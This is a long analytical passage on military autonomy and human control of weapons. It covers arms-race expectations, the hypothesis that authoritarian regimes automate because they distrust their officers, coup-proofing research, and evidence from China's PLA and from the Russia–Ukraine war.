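Suppose each side scores 3 if both keep human approval and 1 if both drop it. If only one side drops it, that side scores 2 and the other 0. Both sides do best if both keep approval. But if officials put the chance that the opponent will keep it at 40 per cent, keeping it is worth 1.2 on average (0.4 × 3) and dropping it 1.4 (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1), so they drop it. At 60 per cent, keeping it is worth 1.8 and dropping it 1.6, so they keep it. The decision changes with the expectation, even though the weapons are the same. If each side thinks the other will probably give up human control, both will give it up, and each will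 believe it was right about the other.

Public statements reinforce these expectations. A Chinese or Russian planner who wants money for autonomous weapons can now quote the American doctrine, just as the American writers cite their adversaries. The claim that "they will do it anyway" is therefore partly about something the officials' own side influences, though that is no reason for officials to keep quiet about what they expect.

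An agreement to keep human approval could in principle hold both sides in the better outcome, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of states and organisations want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. Compliance would be hard to check, because from outside a Patriot battery in automatic mode looks like one whose operators approve each shot, and a drone may need only a software update to operate without human approval. Each side would therefore need a good deal of trust in the other, which the officials quoted here plainly lack.

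### From doctrine to practice

The US Joint Staff says that the new targeting doctrine drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of the future security environment. It therefore rests on more than guesswork, but outsiders cannot check whether the exercises compared forces with and without human approval or counted mistaken attacks. The doctrine is good evidence that senior American officers expect to need more autonomy, but very weak evidence that they are right.

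American plans also put much of their emphasis on the number and cost of weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command, which is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, has an approved mission to build cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers and win "the cost exchange". This means that the weapons should cost less than what they destroy or what the enemy spends to stop them. A force can pursue both goals with a person approving every strike.

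Written rules can also overstate how much care a force takes. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had at least begun to follow the department's six principles for responsible AI. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with those principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

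Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo and, unlike Directive 3000.09, are not binding. But the directive relies on testing, training and monitoring for much of the control that a human in the loop would otherwise provide. If the Pentagon treats those as optional too, its forces could end up without either a human in the loop or the safeguards meant to replace one.

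## The argument that authoritarian states gain because they distrust their personnel

American and British officials mostly expect their opponents to give up human control because those opponents care less about oversight. Robert Work suggested a different reason in a speech on 14 December 2015. He hypothesised that authoritarian regimes see people as untrustworthy and as the weak link in their armed forces, and so will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

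Work did not expect this to make them stronger. He said that the United States would start with an advantage in its people, who had grown up with technology in a democracy, and that he would bet on them over any others. One of his examples was a 2005 chess contest in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat both grandmasters and machines. The example is now dated because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds very little. Work did not promise that the American advantage would last. He said it would be a problem if rivals became better at letting junior leaders experiment and fail, though he thought the change might also make their armed forces more democratic.

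The hypothesis is therefore about what authoritarian rulers want. Their preference for automation gives them an advantage only if they also gain more from it than their opponents do, and if that extra gain exceeds any lead their opponents already have.

### The Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex

The main evidence for the hypothesis was the Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex, a network that connects sensors, a command post and accurate long-range weapons so that a missile can hit a target soon after a sensor finds it. Work told his audience that the Soviet complex "was going to be completely automated". He cited no document or historian, and he did not explain how he knew that distrust was the motive.

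Speed explains the interest in automation at least as well as distrust does. By his own account, the Soviets used the same term for the precision weapons that the United States developed in the 1970s. The American Assault Breaker demonstration in 1977 alarmed them. Within five years, the head of the Soviet General Staff had concluded that such weapons could stop a Soviet offensive as effectively as tactical nuclear weapons. Any army that wanted to match these weapons had a reason to automate, whether or not it trusted its officers.

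Other Soviet practice also fits the hypothesis poorly. As Work described it, the Soviet plan for breaking through NATO's line in Germany relied on successive waves of troops, and Soviet commanders did not much care if NATO annihilated the first two. The plan used up soldiers instead of replacing them with machines. The regime also relied on a duty officer, Petrov, to judge whether the missile alarm of 1983 was real.

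Work also quoted Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, as saying that a fully robotic unit able to operate independently might soon be possible. American targeting doctrine now includes a similar prediction about autonomous systems, so such statements aren't unique to authoritarian states.

### Why a ruler may fear a capable army

The reasoning behind the hypothesis long predates military robots. A ruler needs an army to protect him from foreign enemies and rebels, but an army strong enough to do that can also remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *Protecting the State* (McMahon 2015) describes coups as the most common form of political instability in the world.

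Rulers who fear a coup usually respond by coup-proofing their armed forces. They split them into rival organisations that watch one another, restrict communication between the branches, and promote officers for loyalty instead of merit. A colonel who wants to seize the capital then has to expect resistance from the presidential guard. He can't easily find out whether the air force would support him, and he probably owes his job to the ruler. *Leader survival strategies* (Powell, 2017) cites five studies that found such measures can reduce the likelihood of coups.

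The same measures make an army worse at fighting. If a tank brigade cannot talk to the air force, pilots may bomb its tanks or fail to arrive when it needs them. A general chosen mainly for loyalty may be incompetent. Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016), in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, argue that a ruler who takes these measures also gets much less fighting power from extra military spending.

There is evidence of the harm in civil wars too. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, found that states with more rival forces had a significantly higher risk of civil conflict. In a later article, he adds that the problem is worst when a ruler is reluctant to send his most trusted units away from the capital. Rebels in a distant province then face only the troops he has deliberately kept weak.

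Coup-proofing can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* describes political scientist Erica De Bruin's comparison of four governments that created new forces to balance their armies. The governments of Sierra Leone and Cuba set up paramilitary police and succeeded. Ghana's government created a presidential guard, Mali's created a popular militia, and both fell to coups. In her wider statistical data, new militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt. One likely reason is that existing officers resent a rival force, and they might resent a robot force controlled by the ruler just as much.

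### What a distrustful ruler buys instead

Brown and colleagues tested whether rulers who have weakened their armies in this way look for other sources of strength when a foreign enemy threatens them. In global data for 1970–2001, they found support for the predictions that such rulers pursue chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and that they form alliances. This is the best evidence for the general idea behind Work's hypothesis, because both provide strength that does not depend on a capable army.

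The data end long before modern autonomous weapons appeared, so they cannot show that rulers treat these weapons as another substitute. Rulers might not, because armed drones are far more useful to a plotter than nuclear missiles or an ally's troops. A general cannot easily take over a presidential palace with a nuclear missile, and an ally's troops answer to their own government.

Even so, obedient machines could ease the ruler's dilemma. In an example with invented figures, he faces a 30 per cent chance of invasion over the next ten years, and he loses power if he loses the war or if his officers stage a successful coup.

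| | Chance of winning a war | Chance of a coup | Chance of staying in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable army | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| Coup-proofed army | 50% | 5% | 81% |
| Coup-proofed army with obedient machines | 70% | 5% | 86% |

If an authoritarian ruler can choose only between a strong army that might overthrow him and a weaker one that is less of a threat, he picks the weaker one. Machines that obey only him let him recover most of the lost fighting power without the risk of a coup.

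Now suppose that an elected government with a capable army and no fear of a coup buys the same machines, and its chance of winning against the same invader rises from 80 to 85 per cent. The authoritarian ruler has gained 20 percentage points, compared with the elected government's 5, but his forces are still weaker. He would catch up only if machines did so much of the fighting that the quality of the remaining soldiers hardly mattered.

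Failing communications could have a similar effect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Democracy’s Tactical Advantage* covered an event where Work appeared with General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Selva said that Western units mostly use their datalinks to see what other units see, so they can still operate when the links fail, though somewhat less efficiently. He said that central leaders in a rival country, which he would not name, use the links to issue individual orders, and that without the links the troops "don't know what to do".

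Both men presented this as an American advantage, which Work credited to mission command. But if Selva's description is accurate, the rival also has more to gain from weapons that can finish a task without a communications link. Such a weapon replaces an officer who would have stopped and waited for instructions, whereas an American captain might have found a way to carry on without them.

### When the army is loyal anyway

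A chapter by McMahon and fellow political scientist Branislav Slantchev challenges the dilemma itself. They use a game-theoretic model to work out what a ruler and his generals would each do if both pursued their own interests. Generals who overthrow the government during a foreign threat also have to defeat the foreign enemy, which makes a coup less attractive.

In a simplified example, ruling the country is worth 10 to a general, his present post is worth 4, and a coup succeeds 60 per cent of the time and leaves him with nothing if it fails. In peacetime the coup is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10), so he attempts it. Then a powerful neighbour mobilises. If the country would survive an invasion 80 per cent of the time under its present ruler but only half the time after a coup, loyalty is worth 3.2 (0.8 × 4) and the coup 3 (0.6 × 0.5 × 10), so he stays loyal.

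In the model, a ruler who knows that the threat is serious can therefore strengthen his army without fearing it. Coups become likely when he and his generals disagree about the threat, usually because they know more than he does. If that is right, a ruler who can see a major war coming needs obedient machines less than the guardianship dilemma suggests. He might gain more from surveillance software that let him assess the enemy independently, as long as the generals did not control its data.

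In another chapter, McMahon argues from Iraq's experience in its war with Iran that a ruler can appoint officers with strong ties to his regime and trust them with more power, without the restrictions that cripple other coup-proofed units. Loyal officers can thus substitute for automated systems, although a ruler can probably find only a limited number who are also competent.

### Money, repression and the law

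Some states have plenty of money but few well-trained soldiers, and automation lets them buy some of the skill they lack. Guidance modules for drones, for example, help average pilots more than skilled ones, so a force with weak personnel should gain more from the same purchase. This advantage is limited because someone still has to repair the drones, notice when the enemy changes its decoys and get the software altered. A state short of skilled people will have to hire foreigners to do this or leave the work undone. The argument also applies to any rich country with a weak army, authoritarian or not.

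Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, looked at repression instead of war in a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. She drew on a theory by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, in which a leader survives by rewarding the group whose support keeps him in power. That group includes police and militias, because he relies on them to frighten everyone else. With weapons that could track and attack opponents by themselves, he would rely less on people who expect money or status and might change sides.

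Roff considered the objection that every government needs a large bureaucracy. She replied that the past may be a poor guide, because no regime has yet had the means to repress people without relying on other people. She also accepted that a population might rise up against such a system. Her argument is not based on data, and it assumes machines that can handle a city's population, which is harder than following a truck.

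A commenter on Duck of Minerva suggested a version that needs much less advanced technology, in which people would operate riot-control robots from a few buildings. There would be fewer operators than ordinary riot police, digital records would show what each one did, and a few armed loyalists could guard many unarmed operators.

Robots used for internal security could free troops for a foreign war, though they would not win it themselves. If a ruler keeps three good brigades near the capital because he fears an uprising, and robots can do that job, he can send the brigades to the front.

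The argument from law is that authoritarian states can deploy weapons without slow legal reviews and collect data without consent. The difference in weapons rules is smaller than this implies, because American policy mostly requires testing, and a state that skips the tests will find more of the faults in combat. Freedom to collect data helps mainly with domestic surveillance, since even millions of photographs of faces at railway stations will not train software to recognise an enemy tank under a net.

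### Who controls the machines

Whoever holds a military machine's codes, writes its updates or has access to its control room can control it. Automation therefore requires the ruler to trust a smaller group of programmers, technicians and operators instead of soldiers. In the example above, the machines helped the ruler because they left the risk of a coup at 5 per cent. If they raised it above about 11 per cent, he would be safer without them.

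A smaller force is cheaper to pay and easier to watch, but a conspiracy within it is easier to hide. Suppose plotters need a tenth of the capital's garrison. With 10,000 soldiers, they must recruit 1,000 people. If robots replace all the soldiers and each operator controls five robots, they need only 200 of the 2,000 operators. If each recruit has a 0.2 per cent chance of betraying the plot, it has a 14 per cent chance of staying secret with 1,000 plotters and a 67 per cent chance with 200. A programmer who can slip a hidden command into an update may not need any accomplices.

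The ruler can protect himself by dividing control, for example by requiring codes from three officials who dislike one another before the robots can fire. But if each official is reachable 90 per cent of the time, all three are reachable only 73 per cent of the time, and an enemy can reduce that further by attacking one of them. This is coup-proofing applied to software, and it reduces fighting power as older forms of coup-proofing did.

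Rulers who import their systems also have to trust the supplier. A small state that buys from a foreign power has much more reason to worry about its supplier than the Pentagon had to worry about Anthropic, because the small state cannot sue the supplier in its own courts or easily find another.

Officers may also stop a ruler from buying robots. *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival* (2017) estimates the risk of a coup from several indicators of an army's willingness and ability to stage one. It finds that leaders do less coup-proofing when the risk is higher, which it attributes to the army's ability to threaten action if they try to weaken it. If officers see robots as another way to weaken the army, the rulers who need them most, those at high risk of a coup, may not dare to buy them.

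### Distrust and bad data

Coup-proofing conflicts with the use of headquarters software such as Maven, which needs the branches of the armed forces to share data. To use it, a ruler who forbids his air force to talk to his tank brigades would have to connect their computers, and a plotter could use the same connection.

Fear also distorts what people report. Suppose a brigade has 60 working tanks, and officers at three successive levels each add 10 per cent to please the level above. The ruler's planning software will then count about 80 tanks and may recommend an attack that needs 75. A purge can make this worse, because the surviving officers learn what happens to people who deliver bad news. In *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, an interview by Gultasli, the University of Georgia public administration scholar Jason Anastasopoulos argues that the effects of AI depend on data quality, institutional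 incentives and the type of regime using it. He is talking about government in general, but the point applies to armies.

This objection applies less to systems that use sensor data, which is not exaggerated to please a commander. An engine sensor, for example, could show leaders in the capital that a tank does not run even if its colonel claims that it does. Missile defence relies almost entirely on sensors, so distrust between officers should affect it much less. The objection applies most to planning and logistics, where people supply many of the facts, and to judging whether an attack worked, where they have the strongest reason to lie.

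### Democracies have reasons to automate too

The United States, Israel and other democracies built many of the best-known automatic weapons, including Phalanx, Patriot and Iron Dome, without fearing that their personnel would stage a coup. CNAS's *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016) notes that discussion of military robots had focused on the United States because of its extensive use of drones, and warns that this focus could hide developments elsewhere. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* describes both democracies and autocracies as trying to replace human fighters with autonomous systems.

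Elected leaders have a particular reason to want machines, because voters may punish them for casualties. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that replacing soldiers reduces the human losses from going to war and so the political damage. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* adds that the weapons also reduce the money and materiel needed to use force. A government may therefore enter wars it would otherwise have avoided, so a country that acts on this motive will not necessarily benefit.

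The speech with the hypothesis about authoritarian regimes also shows that the Pentagon wants to save lives and labour. Work said that if, in ten years, the first thing through a breach in enemy defences was not an unmanned system, "then shame on us". He described a programme to reduce cockpit crews and plans for one commander to direct a swarm. Ukraine has the same motives.

Statistics could help separate these motives from distrust, but the available test concerns AI trade in general. In *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Unver and Ertan asked whether authoritarian countries import AI from China and democracies from the United States. They used three datasets, from Stanford University, the Carnegie Endowment and the World Bank, and multinomial logit, which estimates how a country's characteristics change the probability of each of several outcomes. Both exporters sold to both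 kinds of regime, and China sold to more countries. The buyer's regime type drove American exports but not Chinese ones.

The result is a reason to doubt that regime type alone explains who buys AI from whom. It provides little evidence about weapons, however, because an authoritarian country might import as much AI as a democracy and use far more of it in its army, or build its own. The American pattern may also reflect which customers the US government chose more than what those customers wanted.

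A better test of Work's hypothesis would be to look at which jobs each state automates first. A government that mainly wants to avoid casualties should start with the most dangerous work, such as clearing mines or leading an assault. One that mainly distrusts its personnel should start where disloyalty would hurt it most, with the units that guard the capital and the officers who control its most powerful weapons. If authoritarian states automate mine clearing but still rely on people to guard the capital, distrust is probably not what drives them to automate.

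## Evidence from China and Russia

Chinese military writers have debated which decisions machines should take over first. Their answers make it possible to check part of Work's hypothesis that authoritarian rulers turn to automation because they distrust their own people. Most of these writers serve in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which belong to the Communist Party rather than the state.

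### The order in which China would automate

Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for a form of war shaped by artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. Chinese theorists place it third in a series, after mechanized warfare, which depended on tanks, ships and aircraft, and informatized warfare, which depended on networks and data. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon". In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida found that the theorists disagree about whether it will be a revolution or just a more advanced kind of informatized warfare, largely because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

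In 2019 Yuan Yun and two co-authors, writing from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, proposed dividing command between people and software by level.

| Level | Examples | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | Air defence, missile defence, defence of computer networks | Software, unless the case is politically sensitive or unusually complex |
| Campaigns | Planning operations, choosing targets, allocating resources | People, who hand over part of the work |
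| Strategy | Starting and ending combat, controlling weapons that cause mass casualties | People, with software in a supporting role |

Yuan and his co-authors justified automation in the tactical row by reaction time, because a person may be too slow to stop a missile. American ships and Patriot batteries have automatic modes for the same reason. Yuan and his co-authors reserved the decisions in the bottom row for people, although a ruler who mainly feared disloyalty would worry most about those decisions, because a hostile general could do him the most harm there. But they work for the military and may want to protect its most important jobs, so their proposal is better evidence of what the PLA's theorists want than of what Xi Jinping, the Party leader, wants.

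Some of their colleagues would go further, including Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defence University, who thought that neural networks might eventually make strategic decisions without any human involvement. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 by the PLA Daily, the official military newspaper. Of these, 132 dealt with military AI, and decision-making was the most common use, with 40 articles. Some writers forecast that AI would first find past battles that resemble the present one, then draft whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions during combat. Others expected people to remain in charge for the foreseeable future. Many warned about bad data, weapons going out of control and accidental escalation, so Takagi concludes that the PLA understands the risks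 well.

### Fifty years of "command automation"

China's interest in automating command is much older than its interest in AI. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) traces it to 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai approved a pilot project in the missile force. In 1978 the Central Military Commission, the Party body that runs the PLA, extended the programme to the rest of the armed forces. Progress was difficult in the 1980s because China lagged in computing and communications. The systems China did build were fragmented and shared little data across the services, so in the early 2000s the PLA introduced common standards and a joint command platform.

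The name "command automation" is misleading, because it meant computers and communications that carried reports and orders, while officers still made the decisions. Kania explains the later investment mainly by China's wish to catch up with the United States and NATO, especially after the Gulf War and the Kosovo air campaign showed what networked forces could do. Fear of a coup might have played some part at the start, since the pilot project began two years after Lin Biao, the defence minister, died in a plane crash while fleeing after an alleged plot against Mao Zedong. But sending orders faster does little to protect a leader from officers who refuse to obey them.

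### Commanders and commissars

Chinese commanders share authority with political commissars, officers responsible for the Party's control of their unit. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (Wirth, 2025) describes how commissars and Party committees keep personnel decisions and political teaching in line with Party policy, down to the smallest units. Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army officer and former attaché in Beijing, argues that commissars have as much power as operational commanders and that AI weapons will make this problem worse, according to The Washington Times (2025).

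Shared authority could limit how much time software saves. Suppose a staff needs an hour to write a plan, and the commander and commissar need half an hour to agree on it. Software that writes the plan in a minute cuts the total from 90 minutes to 31. Xi could shorten the half hour spent reaching agreement only by weakening a safeguard he values.

However, shared authority could make automation more attractive. The commander and commissar could agree before a battle which targets an air defence system may attack, and the system could then apply those rules without another meeting. Sharing authority may also cause less friction than the formal structure suggests. Wirth notes that the PLA now recruits commissars from its own ranks and that they see themselves as soldiers rather than civilian overseers.

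He finds a more general obstacle in Xi's concentration of power. PLA doctrine calls for mission command, but strict Party discipline encourages officers to pass decisions upwards. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, suggests that this centralisation may also stop the PLA from using decision-support systems well. An officer who has to wait for permission may gain nothing from software that gives him a good plan ten minutes earlier.

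### The case that software will stand in for officers

From 2015, Chinese leaders complained publicly that some commanders could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. They called these failings the "five incapables". The PLA has not fought a major war since its invasion of Vietnam in 1979, so few of its officers have been able to learn these skills in combat. Software that assesses the situation and proposes plans would address several of these weaknesses.

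The most detailed evidence that the PLA wants such software comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a report by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find and translate the requests, then read many of them themselves.

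One PLA request was for software to help commanders with "programmatic planning" in response to major events. Another was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for programs that would predict political tensions and social unrest from news and social media. Many budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, which suggests that the PLA was trying out many ideas.

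Probasco and colleagues think decision support may appeal particularly to the PLA because it lacks trust in its officers' decision-making skills. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, their Foreign Affairs article, CSET's *China’s AI Arsenal* (2026), warned that the PLA might be tempted to use AI as a substitute for a weak and inexperienced officer corps. They expected this to cause mistakes, such as misreading an opponent's military or diplomatic signals, so they were not arguing that China would gain an advantage.

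The requests are strong evidence that the PLA is interested in these systems, but not that it uses them. They exclude classified projects, and the researchers could not tell which requests produced working systems. The researchers also chose not to count requests by type, because many were vague or covered several tasks. The study therefore cannot show whether the PLA wants decision support more than other armies do, or whether demand rose as the purges of senior officers spread. The researchers attribute the demand to bad officers based on their wider knowledge of the PLA, because the requests for decision support that the study quotes describe only what the software should do.

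This account also differs from the case for coup-proofing because it concerns distrust of officers' competence rather than their loyalty. Either kind of distrust gives a leader a reason to want machines, but a democracy with inexperienced officers would also have reason to doubt their competence. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, comes closest to Work's version. She writes that if corruption persists among senior officers, China's leaders could seek AI-enabled command to get around potential disloyalty. This is a specialist's conditional forecast, and she places such systems in the distant future.

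Some of the requests suggest that AI could also be used against disloyalty by monitoring people instead of replacing them. The PLA asked for software that would monitor mobile phones and score "personnel" by the dangerous websites on which they had registered. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the people monitored would be soldiers or outsiders. If they were soldiers, a distrustful leader could buy such software now, whereas no machine can do a general's job.

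### The purges at the top

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. They were the commission's last two members with substantial operational experience. Of the six members Xi appointed to serve under him in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin was left, and he had made his career investigating breaches of discipline. Lim (2026) reported in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the commission, which normally has seven members, still had just two in August.

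The purges also left gaps below the top command. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had a permanent holder and nearly half had an interim one. The Strategist's *With the promotion of new generals, Xi prioritises internal control* (2026) describes how the government had begun to promote new generals by the summer. Lim argues that Xi could have refilled the commission at a single Party meeting, so he must be willing to tolerate the gaps. In Lim's view, Xi does not fully trust his army's competence, so he removes its commanders and invests in AI, hoping that machines will make up for the loss.

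The timing only partly supports this explanation. The requests in the CSET study date from 2023 and 2024, after the purges had begun but more than a year before they reached Zhang Youxia and Liu. Xi's complaints about incapable commanders are older. The purges may have made it more tempting to replace commanders with software, but they cannot explain why the PLA first wanted the software. The PLA has also tried to improve its officers. Kania describes a large increase in realistic exercises against specialised opposing forces, new courses on technology, and efforts to train junior commanders to make decisions. She warns against dismissing the progress of the past decade. An army that expected software to replace its commanders would have less reason to put so much effort into training them.

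### What the PLA Daily prints about commanders

Lim tested the substitution argument against the PLA Daily, which the commission publishes. He collected more than 145,000 articles published from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. He then searched the full text for combinations of Chinese words and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming human authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander.

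The number of articles affirming human authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase. Articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share affirming human authority grew from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so most of the increase reflects more writing on the subject. His figures support the narrower conclusion that growing enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the rule that a person decides.

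The authors usually defend that rule on professional grounds, arguing that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war. Arguments about operations outnumber arguments about Party control by more than 20 to one, though Lim cautions that an officer who writes about battlefield responsibility may also be defending his profession against political interference. According to DT Next, the newspaper's preferred model is "humans plan and AI executes".

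Lim's keyword search measures how often a phrase appears, and he does not claim that it shows what each article argues. An article that mentions human authority once in closing counts as much as one that discusses it for a page. An official newspaper also cannot show what officers privately believe. Lim treats the articles as evidence of the institution's authorised position, and he concludes that Xi would be imposing substitution on an army that officially rejects it.

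That conclusion is hard to accept in full because Xi chairs the commission that publishes the newspaper. If he wanted officers to read that software would replace commanders, he could tell the editors to print that. He may agree with the official position, or he may see it as a harmless way to reassure officers worried about their jobs.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Lim's articles are about authority, while Bresnick and his co-authors are worried about competence. A newly promoted general might use software that ranks three plans, and always choose the top one because he cannot tell which is best. He would still make the final decision, as the PLA's official rule in the PLA Daily requires, but the software would have replaced his judgement, which is what the CSET researchers fear. In this report's terms, he would be in the loop and suffer from automation bias.

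American and British officials have predicted that their adversaries will give up human control. In public, the PLA endorses human control over command in general, though some of its theorists would hand air and missile defence to software. American forces already use automatic modes for those tasks. Public statements are weak evidence of what a secretive army will do in war, but the PLA's do not suggest that China has already rejected human control.

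### How fear could corrupt command software

Lim's second argument would apply even if Xi did want machines to take over. Frightened officers have long exaggerated their units' readiness, and Lim argues that the purges lead command software to learn from such false reports. A leader who might have doubted a flattering general may then trust the same error because it came from a machine.

Suppose brigades practise a night river crossing 100 times and succeed in 50, but their commanders report half of the failures as successes. The records show 75 successes, so the software estimates a 75 per cent chance of success and recommends a crossing that actually has a 50 per cent chance. Collecting more reports would make the wrong estimate look more precise, because the statistical margin of error falls from about 8 percentage points either way with 100 reports to less than 1 point with 10,000.

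Some evidence suggests that false reporting is a problem. Lim cites disciplinary rules from late 2025 in which the commission condemned units that fake training results or readiness for war. Mentions of data fabrication in Lim's collection rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. Yang (2026), in *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*, expects senior officers to suppress their professional judgement and submit distorted information to stay in favour. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) likewise describes subordinates who filter intelligence to suit the leadership.

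PLA writers know that AI needs good data. Articles linking AI to data quality rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and they discuss problems such as a model that directs fire at minor targets because its training examples were unbalanced. More than a hundred articles discuss both AI and data integrity, but Lim found none that connected the pressure to please superiors with the data on which military AI depends. Lim suggests that the writers may not see the connection, or may be unable to publish it because that would mean blaming Xi's own campaign. In either case, the PLA cannot debate the problem openly in its own newspaper, though its officers could still work on it in private.

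A purge could also improve reporting by removing officers who had faked results to hide theft or incompetence, but only if their replacements felt safe enough to report bad news. Xi could rely less on the new officers' honesty by having independent observers check some exercises, though the observers would also need to be protected from retaliation. They could compare officers' reports with the opposing force's account of who won and with instrument records of where each vehicle was and when it was hit. If they checked 20 of the crossings in the example and found 10 successes instead of the reported 15, programmers could correct the estimate.

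Lim expects false reports to affect sensor-fed systems much less, because these systems barely use officers' reports. Most of the targeting requests in the CSET study were about finding, identifying and tracking targets, and many of the others were about watching the sea. This part of the Chinese effort could succeed even if every readiness report were false, and it matters a great deal to the US Navy. People still have to label much of the training data, and an enemy can use decoys or camouflage, but democracies face these problems too.

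Fear can also stop people from connecting their systems. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, treat integration as the key to the PLA's plans for intelligentization. According to Yang, the Joint Staff Department oversees the command and intelligence networks, and the purge left it without a chief. He adds that senior officers may now avoid one another because frequent contact could look like forming a faction.

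### Chinese trials and what is in service

Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post reported that scientists at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang had given an AI commander supreme authority over a whole simulated force in large computer war games. They modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, personality and flaws. China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, so the program is used only in the laboratory.

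Copying human flaws suggests that the scientists want a realistic stand-in for a general rather than a better one. A stand-in can play the same battle hundreds of times, which no real general has time to do. The trial shows that software can fill this role in a simulation, where it receives orderly information and its mistakes don't kill anyone.

Another program, War Skull, comes from the PLA's National University of Defence Technology and has competed in war games. Kania lists it among decision-support systems that the PLA has reportedly begun to move towards operational use. She also notes that PLA specialists recognise that a real battlefield is much more complex and uncertain than a war game.

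China has also run trials with software pilots. In 2021 the PLA Daily reported that a program had shot down an experienced fighter pilot in a simulator, and that his unit was using such programs as training opponents. In 2023 Chinese researchers described a dogfight between two small uncrewed aircraft, one flown by software and one by a person on the ground. The software won in about 90 seconds, but the person on the ground could not feel the aircraft move or look around as a pilot in a cockpit could. Like the American results, these concern flying and aiming.

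Public displays are weaker evidence. At the Zhuhai air show in 2018, the state electronics company CETC exhibited a command system supposedly capable of "learning independently", and in 2024 it showed one for joint operations. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets. A parade can show that a vehicle exists, but not how much the vehicle decides for itself or whether it works under jamming.

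Nouwens judges that reliable information is too scarce for outsiders to measure how far the PLA has put AI into its forces. The Decoder describes officers and soldiers already using AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behaviour. This modest use gives an army without combat experience more practice, and it strengthens human commanders, at least if the simulated enemy behaves like the real one.

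Foreign wars may now be a stronger reason for the PLA to adopt AI than distrust is. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reported that a PLA Daily commentary urged faster adoption after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. The commentary called the campaign a turning point and argued that China needed AI to gain an advantage in future wars, much as American officials argue about China.

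### Russia and Ukraine

If distrust and centralised command lead to automation, Russia should have automated more than Ukraine. Russian headquarters tend to issue detailed orders that junior officers have little freedom to change. Early in the full-scale invasion of 2022, several Russian generals died near the front, where they had gone partly because they could not control their units from further back. Ukraine's army inherited some of these Soviet habits, and its soldiers often complain about them, but its drone units have much more freedom to choose their equipment and methods.

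The public record does not show that Russia has automated more than Ukraine, whose use of guidance software is better documented. Russia may have gone further in letting some drones search for targets, but jamming is enough to explain that, whether or not the Kremlin trusts its soldiers. Russia's most successful change in small drones was the fibre-optic cable, which keeps a pilot in control until impact. Russia would probably not have adopted it if its main aim were to remove unreliable people.

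A shortage of soldiers explains the difference between Ukraine and Russia better than distrust of soldiers does. Ukraine has a much smaller population and has tried to replace infantry with robots in some attacks. Russia has been able to recruit more men and has accepted very heavy losses in infantry assaults. A government that can easily replace its soldiers has less need for machines, even if it trusts those soldiers less.

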